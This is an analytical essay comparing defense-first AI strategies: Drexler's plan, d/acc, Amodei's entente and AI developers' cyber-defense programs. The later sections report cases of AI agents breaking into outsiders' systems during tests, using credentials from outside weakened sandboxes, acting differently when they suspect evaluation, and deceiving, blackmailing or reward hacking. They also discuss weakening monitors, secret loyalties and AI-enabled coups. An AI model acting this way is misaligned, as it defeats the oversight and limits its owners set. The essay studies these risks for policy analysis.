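GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the American government's testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Defenders can download it too, including those who never qualified for Glasswing.

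### What attackers have done so far

Attackers already use AI, although the public evidence doesn't yet show the wave of destruction that some people feared. The 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical risk. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups, as the commentator foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Security* page announced a report on operations the company had disrupted, which had tried to misuse Claude over the previous eight months.

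A company can catch misuse only on its own service, so someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers leaves no record with Z.ai. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely say which tools they used, and investigators may need months to understand a break-in.

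The best count of what happened to the flaws Anthropic found has a similar problem. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a website's database. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. It could also mean that defenders fixed them in time, which is what Glasswing was supposed to achieve, or that some attacks went unnoticed.

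The published figures cannot show how many attacks the head start prevented, because that depends on which flaws attackers would have found and used without it. Anthropic's May update describes one attack that Mythos Preview helped to stop, but that attack did not exploit a software flaw. A criminal had taken over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and the model helped the bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

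## How much of Drexler's proposal is left in the later strategies?

The later strategies all keep Drexler's central idea of using powerful AI for defense first, but none keeps the two conditions his plan depended on: time to prepare without opposition, and security services that favor nobody. Drexler himself no longer counts on the first condition.

### Did the others get the idea from Drexler?

The evidence that these ideas share an origin is stronger than the evidence that Drexler influenced the later writers. Both Drexler and Buterin built on differential technological development. Drexler took the term from Bostrom, while Buterin credited the idea to the effective altruism movement and recommended a 2022 account of it by Oxford researchers. Drexler had also written his report at Oxford, so the two drew on much the same circle of writers. But Buterin never names Drexler in the essay that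 introduced d/acc.

The closest link to Drexler's proposal is the Open Agency Architecture, a design for AI systems that Buterin praised in that essay. In this design, separate components make plans, carry them out and interpret information from the world, and people give feedback in between. The Alignment Forum's entry *Open Agency Architecture* names Drexler and a researcher known as davidad among the people behind it. Drexler had argued for "open agencies" of this kind in place of single, opaque agents. The fuller design came from davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he later called largely outdated. Buterin used this idea, which Drexler helped develop, to explain how people could stay in charge of capable AI, not how to build defenses with it.

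Amodei points to other sources. He took the name of the entente from RAND, and his precedents are Atoms for Peace and the end of the Cold War. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by citing what its own model could do to software. Any direct link from Drexler to Amodei or to the AI companies' programs remains unproven, and the similarities could have arisen without one. For example, a company that finds its model can break into most software could think of warning the people who maintain it without drawing on Drexler's theory.

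### What happened to the four steps?

| Drexler's step | d/acc | Entente | AI developers' cyber programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design contests between attack and defense | Changed: many separate projects | Changed: AI research on weapons as well as defenses | Kept, for software only |
| Ample defenses in place before the threat | Kept, with many owners | Changed: early military superiority | Kept, with a lead of months |
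| Surveillance of what untrusted actors could physically do | Mostly dropped: sensors look for microbes | Changed: members watch rivals, with limits at home | Changed: companies monitor how customers use models |
| Enforcement against physical threats | Mostly dropped, apart from liability and an emergency pause | Kept, but one side holds the power | Changed: companies block requests and withdraw access |

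Drexler's design contests carry over best to software, where they are easiest to run. He needed physical simulations because nobody can release a new weapon just to test it. With software, a defender can copy a program, let an AI system attack the copy, patch it, and attack it again, and the result applies to the real program.

Even so, the cyber defense programs lack the safety margin that Drexler got by favoring the attackers. A company that checks its code with Claude Mythos learns what a model as good as Mythos can find, but next year's attackers may have a better one. The programs also search only existing software, while Drexler wanted to survey nearly everything anyone could build.

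D/acc departs furthest from Drexler's proposal on surveillance. His system would need much the same surveillance powers that Buterin fears AI will give to despots.

Buterin's sewage tests and air sensors can detect a virus without watching any particular person, but only after someone has released it. Drexler's surveillance is supposed to reveal the threat beforehand. d/acc therefore protects privacy but gives a later warning, so it relies more on filters and fast vaccines.

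### Who gets time to prepare?

Software defenders come closest to the unopposed preparation that Drexler assumed. An attacker can't stop Mozilla from fixing Firefox, but can search the same code for flaws at the same time. Just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar skills. People who install air filters also face no opposition, but nobody is holding back AI research while they do it.

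The entente would face opposition from the start, because the governments it aims to overtake or hold back have spies, hackers and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Of the three strategies, it is the most likely to provoke an attack before preparations are complete.

### Who could provide impartial security?

A software patch is more impartial than an army. If Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in Linux, the repair protects servers in China as well as in the United States. But Anthropic decides who can use the model that found the flaw, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals.

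Buterin wants many providers because he doubts that people would trust any single one. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. The possible monopolists included a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Many of the voters were probably Buterin's followers, and he asked about AI in general, not a security service. But a service on Drexler's scale would need a similar head start, and its builders would have to overcome similar distrust.

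Drexler has since moved from an impartial provider toward rules that let rivals check one another. *Security without Dystopia* (July 2024) proposes structured transparency, which means revealing particular facts to inspectors while keeping the rest secret. He argues that this avoids a choice many people consider unavoidable, between invasive surveillance and vulnerability. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of 27 essays, lists some of the tools: automatic redaction, limits on how many questions inspectors may ask, fixed periods of access, and permissions that several parties must grant together.

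In biology, for example, an AI system might compare every order for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences. It would keep harmless orders secret, and could release a suspicious customer's name only if three rival governments agreed. The governments would not have to trust one another to run the system fairly. But they would still have to agree on the list, and any one of them could protect a customer by refusing permission.

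Drexler acknowledges in *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025) that AI able to monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop it brings dystopias to mind. He replies that dystopia has many possible sources and that governing such power will itself require advanced AI. This reply leaves open who would control that AI. A summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an appraisal on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the concentration of economic power and the ways such a world could fail among the questions he leaves underexplored.

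### From early preparation to a late pivot

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single model could now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought his account still fit fairly well because developers were adapting these general models to particular jobs. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, and he thought people would probably build such agents. He expected the greatest danger to come from people who used AI recklessly, maliciously or to gain power. He did not revisit the section on defense, although there would be less time to carry out its plan if general agents arrived sooner.

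Drexler's newer plan is meant for an arms race that is already under way. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), he suggests that governments could continue their competitive policies while preparing to "pivot" to defenses that they deploy together and can verify. Analysts could work out the details in advance without their leaders' endorsement, so the leaders would have a plan ready if the race became frightening enough. Arms companies would have a reason to go along because they would get the contracts to build the defenses.

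Drexler expects the necessary technologies to arrive in stages, starting with provably secure software because AI is already good at writing code and proofs. Tools for structured transparency come next, since they depend on software that rivals can trust. Much greater manufacturing capacity takes longer, and nobody can design and deploy new systems quickly on a large scale without it. Overwhelming, verifiable defenses come last because they need all the rest.

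Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drexler thinks advanced AI could reverse both conditions by designing better defenses and helping inspectors recognize them.

The speed that makes a late pivot possible also makes cheating easier. If a country's factories can produce a million interceptors in a month, they may be able to switch to attack drones the next month. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the factories could make and how quickly they could change over, as well as how many weapons the country had. Drexler's general answer to doubts about defense is that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." But the main difficulty is getting rivals to allow those resources to be put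 in position.

### Why Drexler rejects a race for dominance

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025), Drexler argues that no country has good reason to be confident of winning. A new algorithm may make a rival's shortage of chips much less important. Governments also don't know what their rivals have stolen or developed in secret. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that spent years inside critical American infrastructure, undetected until 2023. Weapons often perform unexpectedly, as tanks and machine guns did in the First World War, and a war between AI systems might involve weapons nobody has seen before.

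He thinks it could be even more dangerous if one country did become confident of winning, because its rival would then see defeat coming and might take extreme measures to avoid it. For example, he says, the rival could set off a nuclear weapon high above the sea. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected data centers hundreds of kilometers away without directly killing anyone. The rival might gamble that the other country would respond in kind and not escalate, much as Katzke and Futerman feared in their critique of racing.

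Drexler also thinks a power would gain less than it seems by taking most of the wealth AI creates. Suppose two equal powers share an economy that AI makes a thousand times larger, and that each doubling of a power's resources is worth the same to it. An even split gives each power about 10 doublings. Capturing 90 percent would give the winner about 10.8, which is hardly worth a war. Even the loser would get 7.6, so a power that fears losing has more reason to worry about its safety than its wealth.

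*Coercive Cooperation* puts rough numbers on the choice. The table gives the payoff to one country.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Country cooperates | +95 | −100 |
| Country seeks dominance | +100 | +100 or −100 |

If both seek dominance and the country has a probability p of winning, its expected payoff is:

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is greater than the 95 it would get from mutual cooperation only if p is above 0.975, so a country would prefer a race only if it were more than 97.5 percent sure of winning.

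But the same numbers make cooperation hard to reach. If the rival cooperates, a country gains five points by seeking dominance. If the rival seeks dominance, cooperating means certain defeat, while racing offers at least some chance of winning. Each country therefore does better by seeking dominance whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation makes sense only if each side would notice the other's bid for dominance early enough to match it, since cheating would then lead to a race instead of an easy victory. This is why Drexler gives so much attention to verification.

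### What could a supporter of the entente answer?

A supporter could argue from Drexler's own timetable that if verifiable defenses arrive last, democracies need other protection until then, and a lead in AI would help provide it. Drexler accepts that a late pivot is compatible with an arms race in the near and medium term. He even wants to use military strength as leverage. In "coercive cooperation", a country that understands the benefits of shared defense presses a reluctant rival to accept it, and builds up its forces further if the rival refuses.

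The payoffs are also open to dispute. They mostly measure material welfare, and Amodei has a reason to change them, because he fears that a stable balance would leave people in dictatorships unprotected. If that concern lowered the value of cooperation from 95 to 50, a coalition would prefer a race once its chance of winning exceeded 75 percent. That is still a high threshold when losing could mean destruction.

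*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says a supporter would have to believe that seeking a decisive advantage through AI gives America's values their best chance of prevailing, even if rivals react with hostility. The paper then argues against that belief. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, is closer to Amodei's position. It calls for the "Free World" to win the race and to avert the dangers any winner would still face.

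Drexler would reply that a country can apply pressure without trying to dominate. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what would happen anyway. "If you attack us, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, and it is easy to believe. Drexler would mostly warn rivals that an unrestrained race could destroy everyone, including the country giving the warning.

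China might not be able to tell the military buildup Drexler proposes from Amodei's until the pivot came. Drexler himself writes that, amid so much uncertainty, seeking deterrence becomes indistinguishable in practice from seeking offensive superiority. But his offer to the rival is better, because the rival would not have to rely on a coalition's goodwill. It would keep its own defenses and could check what the other side had built.

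## How far must people trust AI systems to act on their own?

Every defense-first strategy has to let AI systems take some actions without human approval, because an attack can be over before a person has read the alert. But an AI system that people can't trust is itself a threat. In 2026, AI agents are reliable enough to find and repair software flaws under supervision, but they have also broken into real computers during tests. Newer models seem to behave better, though much of the evidence comes from tests that the models may recognize as such.

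### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler's plan, which relies on bounded services, leaves the fewest decisions to AI systems. Section 27 of his 2019 report divides decisions by urgency. He expects AI to control fast "tactical" actions, such as guiding missiles and trading on financial markets, because anyone who insists on doing these by hand will lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria, but they allow more time, so people can keep making them.

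He mainly argues that a system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. A leader who chooses among them gets nearly all the benefit of the system's intelligence. Letting the system choose too would gain little and add a growing risk, unless the leader could be very confident that it would choose as people wanted.

Drexler thinks a leader could scan the options in an emergency and make a quick gut choice. People could also approve some responses in advance. For example, a power company might let its AI disconnect any control computer within seconds of it sending unauthorized commands, while managers would decide whether to shut down the wider network. Drexler expects few events to be so surprising that they call for an instant change of strategy, especially if leaders have had superb advice beforehand.

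The division is less clear in war. A strategy that people approve in advance can include an enormous and immediate response, as in Drexler's example of nuclear retaliation. If an AI system judged whether an attack had begun, its mistake could start a war even though people had chosen the strategy.

Whoever writes a list of options can steer the person choosing from it. Drexler wants AI advisers to set out the costs, benefits and risks of each option, and he argues that developers need not design these advisers to get their advice accepted. But he concedes that competition may favor systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". If it did, people would make the final choice in name only. If the AI services also went beyond their assigned tasks, Drexler's defense would give an uncontrolled agent worldwide powers of surveillance and enforcement.

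### Putting people inside the process

Buterin doubts that people could stay in charge of a superintelligent machine by giving it orders, because it would know more and think better than they do. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He suspects that, with enough time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

He also disagrees with Drexler about competition, arguing that civilizations in which people "take a back seat" would outperform those in which people insist on control. In *Star Trek*, computers obey the human crews of starships, and Buterin thinks this arrangement might last a decade. When he asked people which future with superintelligent AI they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. The humans in these books live long and comfortable lives, but AI systems called Minds run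 everything, and Buterin thinks the humans are little more than pets.

He would rather involve people at every step. The leading image generators of 2023 took one instruction and did the rest, but he preferred tools that let the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. He argues that regular human feedback gives people less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI. Later, a direct link between brain and computer could cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds.

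A faster link might help defenders less than those numbers suggest, because much of the delay comes from thinking. If an analyst needs 20 seconds to understand a proposed response and two seconds to type an answer, eliminating the typing saves only about 9 percent of the time. Buterin's later steps, such as improving the brain through biology and running human minds on computers, might speed up the thinking. If dangerous AI arrives before those steps are possible, defenders will have to wait for human judgment or act without it.

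Defensive accelerationism is partly protected from this failure because many of its defenses don't need AI to run. An air filter keeps working whether or not anyone has solved alignment, unlike an AI agent that guards a network.

### The entente's dependence on alignment

The entente strategy depends most on AI that acts on its own. At the speed Amodei expects, a single copy could do 10 to 100 hours' worth of further work while a general's staff spent an hour discussing one proposal. With millions of copies running, people could check only a tiny share of the copies' work.

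Amodei doesn't assume that such systems will deserve trust. He notes that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking, and he compares training a model to growing something rather than building it. He rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks rests on a vague argument about incentives, but he considers stranger failures possible. For instance, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game and that it wins by defeating all the other players. He warns that tests and small-scale use might not reveal such a fault, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

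If alignment failed, the coalition's military superiority would make the failure more dangerous. Copies of one model share many faults, so a large force of them could fail in the same way at once, with weapons that no other country could resist. The coalition therefore has to align its systems before its lead ends, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to do so.

### When test agents reached real computers

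Software defenders already use agents that work for hours without supervision. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best aligned so far. But the company also reported that people were using it more autonomously than any earlier model, and that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. Its skill at hacking made it better at working around restrictions.

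Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and the model ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

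Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Because the models had reason to think every target was simulated, these cases are weaker evidence that a model will ignore its limits and better evidence that people make mistakes when they set those limits.

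They also show how hard it is to review agents' work afterward. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some tests with internet access, including the one from January that contained the fourth case, and Anthropic discovered the gap only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found no other cases as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the transcripts Claude reviewed would need more than 75 years of full-time work, so review on this scale requires trusting one AI system to check another.

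Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" when it assessed Claude Fable 5.1, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. It had discussed this reason in its August 2026 risk report.

### What the Mythos 5.2 tests measured

Anthropic's next tests were more encouraging. In November it reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. The model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively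 agreed.

This improvement matters for defensive work because an agent investigating a break-in will probably find passwords. If it found an administrator's password in a log and used it to install a patch without permission, the patch might be good, but the system's owner would no longer control what the agent could reach. At a rate of 3.1 percent, 1,000 opportunities like those in the test would still lead to about 31 such cases, compared with 390 for Mythos 5.

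A real sandbox should have fewer openings than one that testers have weakened on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But Mythos 5.2 may find openings that earlier models would have missed. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Anthropic that the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding flaws in Firefox. The test also provides little evidence about the harm an agent can do with the access it is allowed. An agent could stay inside its sandbox and still write a faulty patch that crashes a hospital's records system.

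### Suspicion of being tested

Good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic's figures are lower, but they measure different things. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this happened especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working very autonomously. Defenders most need to know how an agent will behave in those situations.

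Investigators used tools that read some of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. They found that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how this suspicion changes the model's behavior, or by how much.

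An extreme example shows why the effect matters. Suppose the model also suspected a test in 96 percent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. Every misuse would then have come from the remaining 4 percent, so the rate when the model suspected nothing would be:

3.1 / 4 ≈ 78 percent

If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1 percent whether or not the model suspected a test. The extreme case is unlikely, and a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. But the headline rates alone fit both cases. A defender who wants to know how an agent behaves at work needs evidence from real work, or from tests that the agent can't distinguish from real work.

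### Agents that check one another

Defenders often divide a job among several AI agents. One might find a flaw, another might patch it, and a third might check the patch. Drexler's plan also has AI systems check one another, and he expected that people could easily stop them from colluding.

Checks can also fail without collusion. People in a group often do less because they expect someone else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If AI agents behaved the same way, each of the three could leave the checking to the others, and a patch could pass through all of them without a proper check.

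A company could have one agent do the final check, which would cause little delay when the agents are repairing software. But during a live attack, an agent that had to approve every step could become the same kind of bottleneck as a human manager.

### The case for narrow permissions and review

Much defensive work can wait for human review. When a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch, an hour of review adds little delay. An agent can search a copy of the code without internet access, and a person can read its patch before anyone installs it. The Mythos 5 code-scanning service for companies requires human review (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*).

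This arrangement doesn't require anyone to know the agent's goals. If an agent can only read code and propose changes, a badly aligned one can waste people's time or slip a flaw into a patch, but it can't attack a stranger's computer. A reviewer still has to catch the flaw, which is harder if the agent is much better at security than the reviewer. Tests can catch some mistakes, and formal proofs can rule out others.

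Many urgent responses are narrow and easy to reverse. An agent might isolate an infected laptop or suspend a bank account until a person can look at it. A false alarm would annoy the laptop's owner but do far less damage than letting an attack spread. Drexler's rule works well here because people can decide in advance which small actions the agent may take immediately.

AISI's response to its incident suggests that tighter limits need not stop useful work for long. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its testing about two months after it disclosed the incident. AISI was able to pause because nobody was attacking it through the tests, whereas a hospital under attack can't switch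 off its defenses for two months.

### Why speed may erode the limits

Competition makes these limits harder to keep. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles the number it has infected every five minutes will reach 64 computers in the half hour a defending agent might need to get approval. An agent that can isolate the first computer immediately might stop the worm there. A company whose computers were infected while its agent waited for approval will probably give the agent more authority next time.

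People could lose much of their control without deciding to give it up, because each extension of the agent's authority may be sensible on its own. The company might first let the agent isolate laptops, then servers, and later let it change the rules for the whole network. Reviewers may also become less careful. Someone who has approved 500 good patches in a row is likely to skim the next one, and an employer may question whether the review is worth paying for.

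Faster agents increase the need for automated oversight. AI monitors could keep pace with them, but these monitors are becoming less dependable. A monitor typically reads an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them, and can stop the agent before it causes harm. AISI warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

The case for narrow permissions is strongest for software repair, since the slowest steps already involve people and a bad patch is usually reversible. It is weaker for defending a network during an attack, though companies can still limit agents to actions that are easy to undo. It is weakest for the entente's armed forces, because a rival may let its own AI act first and nobody can undo a missile strike. Amodei's proposed off switch for autonomous weapons could stop a long campaign, but probably not a ten-minute exchange of strikes.

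## Should defensive AI be held by a few or by many?

The best arrangement may differ from one kind of defense to another. It is safer for only a few to hold defensive AI if one attacker could do irreversible damage, and engineered disease is closer to this case. It is safer for many to hold it if they can stop one another. Software is closer to that case, since a single patch protects against every attacker who would have used the same flaw.

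One holder could keep the strongest AI and use it to protect everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner's government project comes closest to this. A coalition could share the AI among its members, as Dario Amodei's entente would. A developer could give access to a vetted list of defenders, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and OpenAI does with its verified users. Or a developer could publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Defensive accelerationism leans toward open release, although many of its defenses, such as air filters, don't need an AI model.

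Only open release is permanent. Under the other arrangements, someone can refuse a user or withdraw access later.

Eric Drexler's services model fits any of these arrangements. In section 34 of his 2019 report, he argues that automated research and development is compatible with both strong and weak centralization. Many separate groups could build AI services and use one another's, or one organization could own the whole collection. So even if Drexler is right that capable services can come before dangerous agents, many people wouldn't necessarily have those services.

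### Why keep it to a few?

Each additional person or organization that holds the AI might misuse it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and respond. When Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could add a new safeguard for all users. Z.ai can't do that for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, and simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in most simulated tests.

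Fewer copies are also easier to guard. If ten members of a coalition each keep a copy of the weights, a spy needs to break into only the worst-protected one. A vetted list avoids much of this problem, because approved defenders send their requests to the developer and never receive the weights. Someone who broke into a defender's network might use the model for a few days but couldn't copy its weights. But a theft from the developer would be especially bad if the model had been secret, since the thief would have a tool that most defenders had never used.

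A small group can also organize repairs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes two joint statements on cryptography that appeared around the start of December. One came from three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency. In the other, eight companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The eight included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose updates reach a large share of the world's phones and computers. If thousands of independent holders had each found a way to break a common cipher, some would probably have used or published it before the replacement was ready. Mowshowitz thinks some such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

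### What if the holder is the danger?

These arguments assume that the few holders are trustworthy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

They describe three routes. The head of a government or company could staff it with AI systems that obey only that leader, leaving no official able to refuse an illegal order. Someone who helps train a model could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and others might then install the model in an army or a ministry. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

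The report considers concentration within the leading AI projects as well as between them. A country with five competing AI companies could still be in danger if only the chief executive and a few colleagues at the strongest company could use its newest model without restrictions. Selling an older model to millions of customers wouldn't remove that danger.

An AI model that finds software flaws for defenders could also find them for people plotting a coup. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* discusses a case from the Forethought report in which armies rely on fully autonomous weapons. During a constitutional crisis, a group with good enough hacking skills could disable some of these weapons and take over others at the same moment. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with very few soldiers and excellent timing.

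Even an honest sole holder is also a single point of failure. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, approved American defenders also lost access to Claude Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Nobody can cut off a hospital this way if it runs a model on its own computers.

Vetting also leaves some defenders without access, because it favors organizations that can produce the right documents and that the developer's government likes. A water company in a country on bad terms with Washington has the same software flaws as one in Ohio, but much less chance of approval. It may benefit from patches to shared programs such as Linux, but no approved organization is likely to check the control software that only it uses.

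In Buterin's 2023 polls, majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, which is some evidence that people distrust a sole holder. But as Buterin describes the polls, they covered only technology too dangerous for everyone to use, so nobody could vote for open release. They are therefore little evidence about whether people would prefer few holders or many. The result surprised Buterin, and it worried him because he thought people might be underestimating the downsides of a ten-year delay.

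### An example with 20 holders

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a single holder has a 5 percent chance of abusing a powerful AI system. The alternative is 20 independent holders, each with only a 1 percent chance. Although each of the 20 is more trustworthy than the single holder, the chance that at least one of them abuses the system is much higher:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

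If one abuser can cause a catastrophe, the single holder is safer. But suppose the other 19 have equally good AI and stop an offender four times out of five. Each holder then has a 0.2 percent chance of causing serious harm, and the total is:

1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4 percent

Now the 20 holders are safer. The ranking changes once they can stop about three offenders in four. It also changes if serious harm takes several holders acting together, as it might if each controlled only part of an army. The chance that two or more of the 20 turn out to be abusers is:

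1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 percent

| What serious harm requires | One holder | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|
| One abuser | 5% | 18% |
| One abuser, whom the others stop four times in five | 5% | 4% |
| Two abusers acting together | 5% | At most 1.7% |
| Three abusers acting together | 5% | At most 0.1% |

With a single holder, the risk stays at 5 percent in every row because that holder needs no partner and has no equal to stop it. The last two figures for the 20 holders are upper limits because the abusers would also have to find one another and agree on a plan.

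The calculation depends heavily on the holders being independent. If all 20 use copies of one developer's model, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone gave that model a secret loyalty, all 20 copies could act against their owners at the same time. The risk is again at least 5 percent, however many holders there are.

Open release raises the number of holders much further. If 1,000 independent holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of abusing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The others would have to stop about 95 percent of abusers to bring the risk down to the single holder's 5 percent. With a million holders, some abuse is nearly certain, and safety depends almost entirely on how well everyone else can defend.

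The table also gives all serious harms equal weight. A single holder that seized permanent control of a country might do far more damage than one bad actor among 20, who would still face 19 opponents. So someone who feared permanent tyranny most could reasonably prefer many holders even in the first row.

### What open-weight models have shown

The best current evidence about open release comes from hacking. No serious attack was publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month after its release, which counts a little in favor of publishing weights, though attacks that use private copies are hard to trace.

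GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, may have been better for defenders, because it was good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, and only sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, while attackers always need one. GLM-5.3's extra skill in writing exploits therefore probably helped attackers more than defenders, so the case for publishing GLM-5.2 was stronger.

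Buterin sympathizes with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models. He says he finds it hard to take seriously the label "distillation attackers", which critics apply to developers who train on American models' outputs. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that public weights reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools. He also argues against judging all open-weight developers under one label.

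Open weights spread power unevenly because users still depend on AI and cloud companies. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. A small hospital would have to rent computers to run it, and the cloud provider could cut off access. Users also depend on a few companies to keep publishing new models, since an old model becomes less useful as attackers get newer ones. But the copies people already have would keep working even if every AI company shut down, which is an advantage over limiting access to a vetted list of users.

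The case for open release is much weaker in biology. If a published model helped someone make a contagious virus, other people with the same model could design a vaccine, but they would still have to manufacture it and give it to millions of people, so they might stop very few attacks in time. Someone could therefore support open models for software and still want to keep detailed knowledge about pathogens out of them.

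### Alexander's Plan C

In November 2026 the question of few or many became an argument over whether AI companies that worry about safety should try to stay ahead of the rest. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started it on October 31 with *Against SURA* (2026), which sorted the AI Futures Project's plans for surviving the arrival of superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades, in which people would study alignment or learn to increase human intelligence, and might also strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

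Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead of the others as they could. When their AI was on the brink of superintelligence, they would agree to stop making it more capable. They would then "burn the lead", spending the time they had gained on alignment research. Just before a less careful company overtook them, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned.

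One careful company that was six months ahead would have six months for the research, and two that were jointly two months ahead would have two. Alexander wants them to wait until late in the race so that extremely advanced models can help with the research. He admits that the plan is dangerous and would be hard to carry out, but he struggles to think of a better one if there is no pause.

Alexander calls the opposing view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its competitors won't, and its employees should quit even if they work on alignment. Likewise, a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing. He objects that this gives up the chance of carrying out Plan C for a tiny improvement, or no improvement, in the chance of a global pause.

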